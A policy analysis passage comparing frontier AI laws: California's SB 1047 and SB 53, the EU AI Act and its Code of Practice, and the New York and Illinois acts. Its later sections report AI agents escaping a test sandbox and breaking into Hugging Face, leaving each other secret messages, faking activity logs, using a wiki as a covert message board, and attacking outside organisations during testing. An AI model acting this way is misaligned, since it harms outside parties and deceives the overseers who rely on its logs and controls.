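Unlike the White House promise on testing, SB 1047 would have covered internal deployment. The company that made Alder, the example model from the first section, would have had to assess the model before using it to write the company's own software.

The bill would not have created a licence. Its Board of Frontier Models would have approved regulations, such as changes to the compute threshold, but not individual models. Developers would have decided for themselves whether a risk was unreasonable, and the state could then have challenged that decision in court. Since developers would not have had to submit their test results before release, the challenge might well have come too late for an open-weight model.

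### The arguments and the veto

*California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* (Crouse, 2024) reported that the AI industry was divided over the bill. OpenAI opposed it, arguing in a letter to Wiener that August that AI's importance to American competitiveness and national security called for federal rules rather than a patchwork of state laws. This argument is mainly about who should regulate, and it doesn't show that the bill's tests would have taken long enough to help a foreign rival.

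The bill's definition of a developer did not mention nationality, so on paper it treated foreign and American companies the same. In practice, California could have put real pressure on companies with offices and customers in the state, but very little on a Chinese laboratory that posted its weights online. The leading American companies would have had to meet the same minimum safety standards, which some of their competitors could largely have avoided.

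Supporters saw the concentration of companies in California as a reason to act there. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action called the veto a setback for responsible development around the world, noting that 32 of the top 50 AI companies are based in California. Governor Gavin Newsom used the same figure in his veto message as evidence of the state's lead.

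The argument about innovation concerned the burden on California's own industry and was separate from the one about China. Wiener called the bill a "commonsense measure" that would codify commitments the large companies had already made, according to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. His description was fair for testing, security and public reporting, but the companies had not promised yearly audits or a shutdown capability, or agreed to pay damages. The $100 million threshold would have spared most start-ups, and the bill proposed a public computing cluster to widen access to computing power.

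Open-weight developers objected more specifically to the limit on release, which was hard to meet because it also counted harm from many modified copies, including ones made by strangers. The shutdown duty was manageable for them because it applied only to copies they controlled. A cautious company might have responded to the limit by keeping its weights private. That would have hurt researchers and small firms that build on free models, but an open-weight release cannot be undone.

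Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024) objected that rules based on a model's size and cost could create a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He said the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and so imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large system. He wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading. He warned about curtailing innovation but did not mention China or any other foreign rival. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act.

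The first objection was partly right. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute threshold, but the $100 million minimum would have stayed, so the law would not have covered dangerous models that cost less to train. But that is a reason to cover more models, and the veto left all of them uncovered. The objection that the bill ignored the setting in which a model is used applies better to harms such as biased hiring decisions than to the harms in this bill, because a model that can help someone build a weapon can do so through an ordinary chatbot. A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law based on disclosure.

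### How far companies kept their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the eight White House commitments. It used only what companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each answer separately, agreed about three-quarters of the time and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the group that joined in September 2023.

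Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights, and the average score was 17%. Stolen weights can give a rival the lead, so companies worried about competition had more reason to keep this commitment than any other. Some may have kept it without saying so publicly, since describing security measures can help thieves. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, because both had agreements giving the American institute direct access to their models.

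These scores measure only the public evidence of good conduct. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, so a company with a low score may have kept its commitments without disclosing it. Other scores are too high, because several companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images although they made no models that produce them. The study also can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did, because companies might have done the same work without them.

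The Seoul promises had a deadline, which made some failures easier to see. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the original 16 signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not kept every part of theirs. Four more companies signed later. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, count eight of the 20 signatories without a published framework, including all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.ai).

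Companies could also publish a framework with little substance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Criteria from mature industries are demanding for a young one, and the grades apply to documents rather than to what companies do. But a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall was avoidable.

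The parts of the frameworks that matter most for unexplained risk are among the weakest. Most companies scored near zero on plans to look for dangers they had not yet identified, and none reached 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many used phrases such as "may consider" about major steps like pausing development. Several measured their risk relative to competitors, which Stelling and colleagues warn could let standards fall across the industry.

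Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023 and weakened it in February 2026. Zhang and colleagues report that the company dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing collective action problems, the difficulty that Askell and colleagues had described in 2019. Zhang and colleagues see the reversal as a reason to write such commitments into law.

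## The European Union's binding duties, 2023 to 2026

The European Union's AI Act requires many of the steps that American companies had only promised to take. Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them from theft. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, can fine companies that do not comply. The rules cover any developer that offers a model in the EU, including American and Chinese companies.

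### How France, Germany and Italy tried to lighten the rules

The Commission's first proposal, in 2021, regulated AI mainly by use, with strict rules for areas such as hiring and medical devices. It set no specific duties for general-purpose models. The European Parliament added some in June 2023, after ChatGPT had made such models famous. That November, near the end of negotiations over the final text, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing those duties. They wanted the law to focus on how people use AI, and wanted developers of the models to follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first.

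France and Germany each had a promising developer, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, and both companies had lobbied against strict rules for models. The United States had a lead to protect, while the French and German governments feared that strict rules would stop European companies from catching up at all.

The compromise of December 2023 gave the three countries part of what they wanted. Most developers of general-purpose models have fairly light duties, the demanding ones apply only to the most capable models, and a code of practice became the main way to comply. But the duties stayed binding, and a few days later President Emmanuel Macron complained that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced.

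### Which models have the strictest duties

The demanding duties apply to a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". The legal definition of systemic risk, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, is a risk specific to the most capable models that significantly affects the EU market, through either the models' reach or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society.

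A model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. According to the law firm Steptoe, the Act presumes this for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order and SB 1047.

Developers can challenge the presumption. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, they may argue that a model's particular characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. That partly addresses Newsom's objection to rules based on size.

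The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that these duties cover open-source models with systemic risk, although open-source developers may be exempt from some of the lighter rules. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that a model will reach it, so the notice may be due long before release.

Article 55 then imposes four duties. The developer must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and document the work. It must assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from the model's development. It must report serious incidents and possible remedies "without undue delay", and it must protect both the model and the hardware it runs on. Article 55 sets no pass mark, and a developer does not need the Commission's permission to release a model.

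The duties began on 2 August 2025 for new models, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. For models already on the market, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) gave a date of 2 August 2027.

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. SB 1047 would have capped the penalty for a first violation involving a $100 million model at $10 million. The Commission can also fine a company for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and hear the company's side. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

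### The Code of Practice, step by step

Article 55 doesn't specify how much testing is enough. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) fills in most of the detail. Bengio was among the independent experts who led the drafting of its safety and security chapter. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting the same legal duties.

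Suppose the company that made Alder, the example model from the first section, has signed the Code. It must first write a safety and security framework, a standing plan for all its models of this kind. In the framework, the company defines tiers of risk, mostly by what a model can do, and the safeguards each tier requires. It also estimates when its models will reach tiers they have not reached yet, and sets points during development for quick tests. The company must have the framework in place at least two weeks before release. It then has five working days to give a copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

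Next the company examines Alder's risks. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each, it runs tests, works out how the harm could happen, and estimates its probability and severity. These are very hard to estimate for an unexplained risk, so the Code requires a safety margin for what the tests might have missed.

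The company may go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable under its own criteria. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict the model or hold it back. Companies set their own thresholds, as they did under the Seoul promises, but must now justify them to a regulator that can demand evidence.

Outside evaluators must also examine Alder unless one of two exemptions applies. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), which grades AI companies on safety, the company is exempt if it has already shown the model to be comparably safe, or if it cannot find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts. For the first exemption, the company compares Alder with an earlier model whose risks are known to be acceptable. Alder must score no worse on relevant tests, and the company must know of no other difference that makes it more dangerous. For the second, a reasonable effort could be a public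 call for evaluators that stays open for 20 working days. If the company finds none, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether to proceed.

The first exemption makes sense for a minor update, and a model that clearly advances the frontier should not qualify for it. The second is more worrying, because qualified evaluators are likely to be hardest to find for the newest dangers.

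An early, stricter draft called for evaluators such as the AI Office to test models independently before deployment, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Industry resisted parts of the drafts. One submission in the Bundestag Lobby Register, Germany's public record of lobbying, objected to giving evaluators "non-restrictive" access and to compulsory reports every six months. The final Code lets companies choose their evaluators. It lists examples of suitable access, such as access to versions of the model with the fewest safeguards. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Code does not specify what "appropriate" access means in practice, and that evaluators often get little time and limited information.

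The results go into a model report for the AI Office. The report describes Alder and how the company expects it to behave, explains why the company considers the risks acceptable, and documents the tests and safeguards. It also includes any outside evaluators' reports or explains why the company didn't use outside evaluators. The report is due by the day of release, but a company acting in good faith can send a short interim version by then and the full report up to 15 working days later. The public may therefore have access to Alder before the AI Office has the full evidence.

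After release, the company must keep monitoring the model and, for its most capable models, must normally update the report at least every six months. The Code also sets specific limits on "undue delay", requiring a first incident report within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death.

### Who signed

By August 2025 more than two dozen organisations had signed the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, saying that other parts of the Code would harm innovation. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. None of the leading Chinese developers signed.

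Meta and the Chinese companies remain bound by Article 55 if they offer a sufficiently powerful model in the EU. A developer therefore cannot undercut its competitors in the European market by staying out of the Code, which makes the Act closer to the shared safety floor in the race models than anything California could have imposed. The floor is still incomplete, because the Commission has little power over a company with no European business, and anyone can copy open weights from a site outside the EU.

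Signing also adds less work if other governments want similar documents. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a group that evaluates frontier models, draws mainly on the Code but also on SB 53, California's disclosure law. A company that sells in both the EU and California can reuse much of its work.

### Competitiveness and American pressure

Worries about Europe's economy grew after the Act entered into force in August 2024. The next month Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, warned in a report for the Commission that heavy regulation was holding back European technology companies. In February 2025 the American vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. The Trump administration then lobbied against the draft Code, and in August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries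 whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies.

In July 2025, European executives leading more than 40 companies, including Airbus and Mistral, also asked for a two-year pause that would have covered the duties for general-purpose models. The Commission published the Code a week later and let those duties begin on time. In September, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, still opposed delaying the Act, according to MLex's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*.

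Two months later the Commission did propose delaying a different part of the law, the rules for high-risk uses of AI such as hiring. The final version, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed those rules from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the delay did not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that the proposal would centralise more enforcement in the AI Office.

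Draghi had suggested a similar division in 2025. He wanted to pause the high-risk rules but said the codes signed by most major developers had clarified their responsibilities. An American critic could fairly object that the EU gave relief to many European businesses and kept the duties that fall mostly on American ones. But those duties also apply to Mistral, and they concern dangers that grow with a model's capabilities, which is a better reason for the difference than the developer's nationality.

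By late 2026, European officials were using competition as an argument for rules. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that Brussels was seeking a global agreement but had not persuaded Trump. According to the report, Brussels warned that fierce competition was leading to the release of powerful models without enough safety testing.

### What the AI Office has done with its powers

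The Commission's powers range from requesting information to removing a model from the market. By 6 December 2026, it had publicly used only the power to request information.

| Legal basis | What the Commission can do | Publicly known use |
|---|---|---|
| Article 91 | Demand documents and information | Requests to more than 30 developers in August 2026; requests to OpenAI and Anthropic by October |
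| Article 92 | Demand access to a model and evaluate it | None announced |
| Article 93 | Require a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None announced |
| Article 101 | Impose fines | None announced |

Article 93 gives the Commission blocking power, although European Commission's *Article 93* allows a structured dialogue with the company first.

The AI Office has few people to enforce the AI Act. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put its evaluation unit at 36 staff. Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, counted 140 staff, 40 of them working on AI safety. Pour Demain, a think tank cited by Lawfare, recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone.

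Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions on Article 55 for developers of systemic-risk models. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that most went to companies not yet in informal contact with the office.

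In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and Anthropic said that Claude had attacked three outside organisations during testing. Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post. In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report on a separate incident, in which its agents had used an Austrian wiki as a message board. Cornelißen notes that a Commission spokesman would not say when the report had arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was on time. The spokesman also said that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases.

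In October the AI Office sent formal requests to both companies after judging that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The office has since asked how many incidents occurred, where they affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards. It has also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, Uuk writes. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

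Any case would face a serious legal difficulty, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Lawyers quoted in October doubted that the Act covered them. But Article 55 requires companies to assess risks that may stem from a model's development, and people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to do so. That argument is easier to make if the model later goes on sale. If the lawyers are right, the Commission has no power over much of the internal deployment described in the first section, even though a test model has already harmed outsiders.

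Enforcement also depends heavily on what companies disclose. Uuk summarises an open letter in which campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell pointed out that the most demanding duties rely on developers' own declarations. The signatories asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results, and to use all its powers.

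### Whether the rules have kept models out of Europe

The best-known cases of companies delaying or withholding AI products in Europe involve laws other than the AI Act. Google postponed its Bard chatbot there in 2023 after Ireland's data protection regulator raised questions. In 2024 Apple held back its Apple Intelligence features, citing EU competition rules for large platforms. Meta withheld Llama models that process images, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment during a dispute over training on Europeans' data. All three decisions came before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began.

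In June 2026 Anthropic halted access to two of its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after an American export order. Constantin reported in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (2026) that the order cut off ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, while some early corporate testers kept a preview version. Later that month the American government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to certain American organisations (Euronews, *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations*, 2026). ENISA was testing the model by September, after five months of negotiations according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Britain, which is outside the EU and its AI Act, also fears losing access to foreign models.

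These cases do not prove that the Act has no effect on European releases. Companies rarely explain their launch schedules, and one could delay a European release or remove features from it without saying why. The paperwork alone is unlikely to cause a long delay, because the framework is due only two weeks before release and the full report can follow. Legal uncertainty is a more plausible deterrent, especially while the scope of the research exemption is unclear. Cornelißen advises businesses that build on these models to plan for losing access to one in the EU, but considers a recall unlikely.

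If the Act delayed some models in Europe, that would not necessarily have helped China overtake the United States. An American company can release a model at home while it finishes its European documents, so the delay would mostly affect Europe. The Act would slow American frontier development only if companies held back a model everywhere to meet European rules, or if the extra work diverted staff and computing power.

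## The American turn to competition and the state disclosure laws, 2025 to 2026

Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. That ended the compulsory reports on training runs and red-team results. Over the next six months, his administration made winning a race with China the main stated purpose of federal AI policy. Congress passed no law to replace the order, and three states wrote their own disclosure laws.

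### How federal policy changed

Trump signed his own order on AI three days later. It set a policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and did not mention China. He told officials to undo anything done under Biden's order that conflicted with that goal, and to write an action plan within 180 days.

The Republican Party had promised the revocation in its 2024 platform, so it was not a response to any Chinese model. On the day of the revocation, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that worked through problems step by step before answering. R1 came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model on several tests. A week later Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train frontier models, lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day. Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry.

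DeepSeek's R1 gave officials a concrete example of a shrinking American lead, but it is weak evidence that scrutiny was the cause. American developers had faced about a year of federal reporting duties and had never needed permission to release a model. The widely quoted figure of about $5.6 million for DeepSeek's costs covered only the final training run of an earlier model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, concluded that the United States should tighten chip export controls, which are unrelated to how much testing American companies do.

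Vice President JD Vance presented the new policy in February at the Paris summit, which followed those at Bletchley and Seoul. He said the AI future would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". He also warned that a country which accepted subsidised technology from authoritarian governments was "chaining" itself to a master, though he did not name China. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's closing statement.

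In June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that officials had used regulation "under the guise of national security". CAISI kept its voluntary agreements with developers and continued to test for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, but with a different justification. It also took on assessing rival countries' AI systems and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

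The White House published *Winning the Race*, its AI Action Plan, on 23 July. It described the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance" and recommended more than 90 federal actions, many of them to remove regulations, build data centres and export American AI. It also called for some scrutiny of frontier models, with CAISI testing them for national security risks in partnership with their developers, and supported research on how models work and how to control them. The plan proposed steering federal AI funding away from states with burdensome rules, while leaving them free to pass "prudent laws".

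None of these documents estimated how much time American developers lose to testing or disclosure. They took the delay for granted, although the argument for removing scrutiny depends on how long that delay is.

### What the companies asked for

The White House had invited public comments on the plan, and the leading developers replied in March 2025. OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek's progress showed the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing". It proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government in place of state rules. It said this would "neutralize" any benefit China gained from American companies having to comply with burdensome state laws. Google also asked the federal government to override state laws on frontier models.

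The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) records that Meta also argued for preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, saying that fragmented rules would hinder innovation. Meta opposed New York's safety bill through industry groups, including Tech:NYC and the AI Alliance.

Anthropic cited the same rivalry but instead asked the government to build up its own capacity to test models for national security dangers and to restrict chip exports more tightly.

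Each company's advice suited its business. Preemption would have cut compliance costs for OpenAI, Google and Meta whatever China did. Anthropic already ran many of the tests it recommended, so official testing would have cost it relatively little. They may still be right, but their agreement that rivalry with China matters is not evidence that state safety laws help China.

### What SB 53 requires

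California's second attempt at a frontier AI law began with a group of experts that Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 and asked for a policy framework (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). Scott Wiener, who had written the vetoed bill, built the new one around transparency. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

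The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. A large frontier developer is one that also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Most of the duties apply only to large developers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, reported in October 2025 that outside analysts put only a handful of models above the compute threshold.

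The duties concern "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

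| Duty | What the developer must do | Deadline | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (large developers) | Publish and follow an account of how it identifies dangerous capabilities, adds safeguards, secures unreleased weights and manages internal use | Review every year; publish major changes, with reasons, within 30 days | The public, with redactions |
| Release report (all frontier developers) | State the model's intended uses and restrictions; large developers also summarise their catastrophic-risk assessments and how far outsiders took part | By the day of release | The public, with redactions |
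| Internal-use summary (large developers) | Summarise any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Incident report (all frontier developers) | Describe any "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | The Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, an appropriate authority such as the police |

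SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its approach to using third parties and to report how much they were involved in assessing each new model, but it does not require outside testing. The company behind Alder, the example model from the first section, could apparently comply by disclosing that it had used none. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier draft would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the young auditing industry time to grow. Legislators dropped the audit requirement before the final vote.

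SB 53 gives the state no power to stop a release and sets no safety standard that a model must meet. Its main legal force comes from requiring a company to follow its own published framework. If that framework commits the company to withholding Alder above a certain level of danger, releasing it above that level breaks the law. But the company writes the framework and can lower the standard as long as it publishes the new version and explains why.

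Companies can also choose which promises to put in the framework that SB 53 requires. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for the law and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document that may go beyond it. This sensibly separates legal duties from aspirations, but a promise found only in the voluntary policy is probably not enforceable as part of the framework. SB 53 separately forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

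Only the Attorney General can seek a civil penalty, of up to $1 million per violation. The penalty clause covers only large developers, for whom $1 million is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. The maximum fine for breaching the EU's duties on general-purpose models is at least 3% of worldwide turnover. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but they face no civil penalty under that clause if they don't.

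The whistleblower rules are stricter. A frontier developer may not punish or silence a covered employee who reports a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and give the person who made the report monthly updates. If an employee shows in court that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

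However, a covered employee is someone whose job is assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, traces this narrow definition to late amendments. An engineer who works on training speed and notices a danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations but may not protect reports of dangers that break no law.

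### The first year in California

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), an implementation guide for laws of this kind. *Trust but Verify* explains SB 53 as a response to the dilemma that acting too early can entrench bad rules, while waiting can leave people exposed to serious harm. The law is meant to produce the missing evidence by having companies design their own safeguards and disclose what they find, while public bodies check the claims. The guide calls the law a critical first step and says that California must strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Some of the people who worked on the guide have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and California's Office of Emergency Services, so it benefits from inside knowledge but is not a detached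 assessment.

The public can read the frameworks and the release reports, but the internal-use summaries and incident reports are confidential and exempt from public records requests. CalMatters (2025) notes that even the versions sent to legislators and the governor may omit what companies call trade secrets. The state's first report on incidents, with all names removed, is not due until 2027. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many reports the state received in 2026, or how useful they were.

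Officials receive more information than the public but have few ways to verify it. They can compare Alder's release report with the company's framework, review incident reports and follow up tips from employees. A company that redacts a published document must keep the full version for five years, which could help in a lawsuit. But the act gives officials no right to test Alder themselves, inspect its training records or order an audit. The internal-use summary covers only assessments the company has made, so a company that assessed nothing in a given quarter has nothing to summarise, although its framework must explain how it handles risks from internal use.

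Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) predicted this weakness before the law took effect. The advocacy group argued that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. It also quoted Newsom's assessment that the bill "does a little, not enough".

The first serious trial of SB 53 came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

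The definition of a critical safety incident explains the official's answer. It covers four kinds of event:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test meant to provoke such deception.

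Nobody was killed or injured in the Hugging Face break-in, and the damage was not known to approach $1 billion, so only the fourth category could have applied. The act excludes from that category tests designed to elicit deception of the developer. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the exclusion covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI was measuring skill at hacking. Later in August, after the official had spoken, outside investigators reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. That looks much more like the fourth category, though the state could still conclude that it did not show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

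The first category should worry anyone who supports speed to protect the American lead. If a foreign government copied Alder's weights, a rival could gain in a day what might otherwise take months. SB 53 would require a report only if the theft led to death or injury. SB 1047 would have required one within 72 hours. It would also have applied to a model that acted without a user's request, so Wiener's claim that it would have covered the Hugging Face break-in is plausible.

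California Attorney General Rob Bonta has since sued OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of making deceptive claims about safety. If the public nuisance claim succeeds, developers could be liable for dangerous testing even when SB 53 doesn't require them to report it.

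Three days later, on 18 November, Newsom released recommendations that resemble the bill he had vetoed and in some respects go further. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposes state safety standards, independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and authority to order an emergency shutdown. It also proposes a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the 2019 paper on cooperation between AI developers, was one of the four expert advisers.

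These are proposals that no company has to follow yet. Newsom has already signed two supporting laws. SB 813 creates a framework for organisations that independently assess AI systems, and AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Both laws address the shortage of auditors that led SB 53's drafters to suggest waiting until 2030.

### New York follows, and Illinois adds audits

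New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California passed SB 53, but the final version draws heavily on California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December on condition that lawmakers change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. They take effect on 1 January 2027, so no developer had to comply in 2026.

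The original bill covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the final text adopts California's definition of a covered model. According to the law firm Davis Polk, there are two tiers of duties, and the heavier tier requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing risk. The amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

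New York's act does not require an independent audit either, and *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists it among the few frameworks without whistleblower protections. The act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. It also creates a dedicated office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that this office can write rules. That power could matter more than the deadline, because New York could use it to demand more detailed disclosures without passing another law, while California's Office of Emergency Services has much less room to add to SB 53.

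On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the third state to enact a frontier AI disclosure law. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act passed the House by 110 to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, and applies to large developers under the same $500 million revenue test, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the act goes significantly further than the other two states' laws by requiring developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The requirements for disclosures to the state and whistleblower protection start in January 2027, and those for the framework and audits start in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

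The auditors will check whether a company has followed its own framework. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) presents this as making companies prove their safety steps, and the audits do answer the complaint that nobody verifies compliance with SB 53. A company with a weak framework can still pass, however, and most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded in 2025 were weak. For an unexplained risk, an auditor might confirm that the company ran every test it promised without learning whether those tests could have detected the danger.

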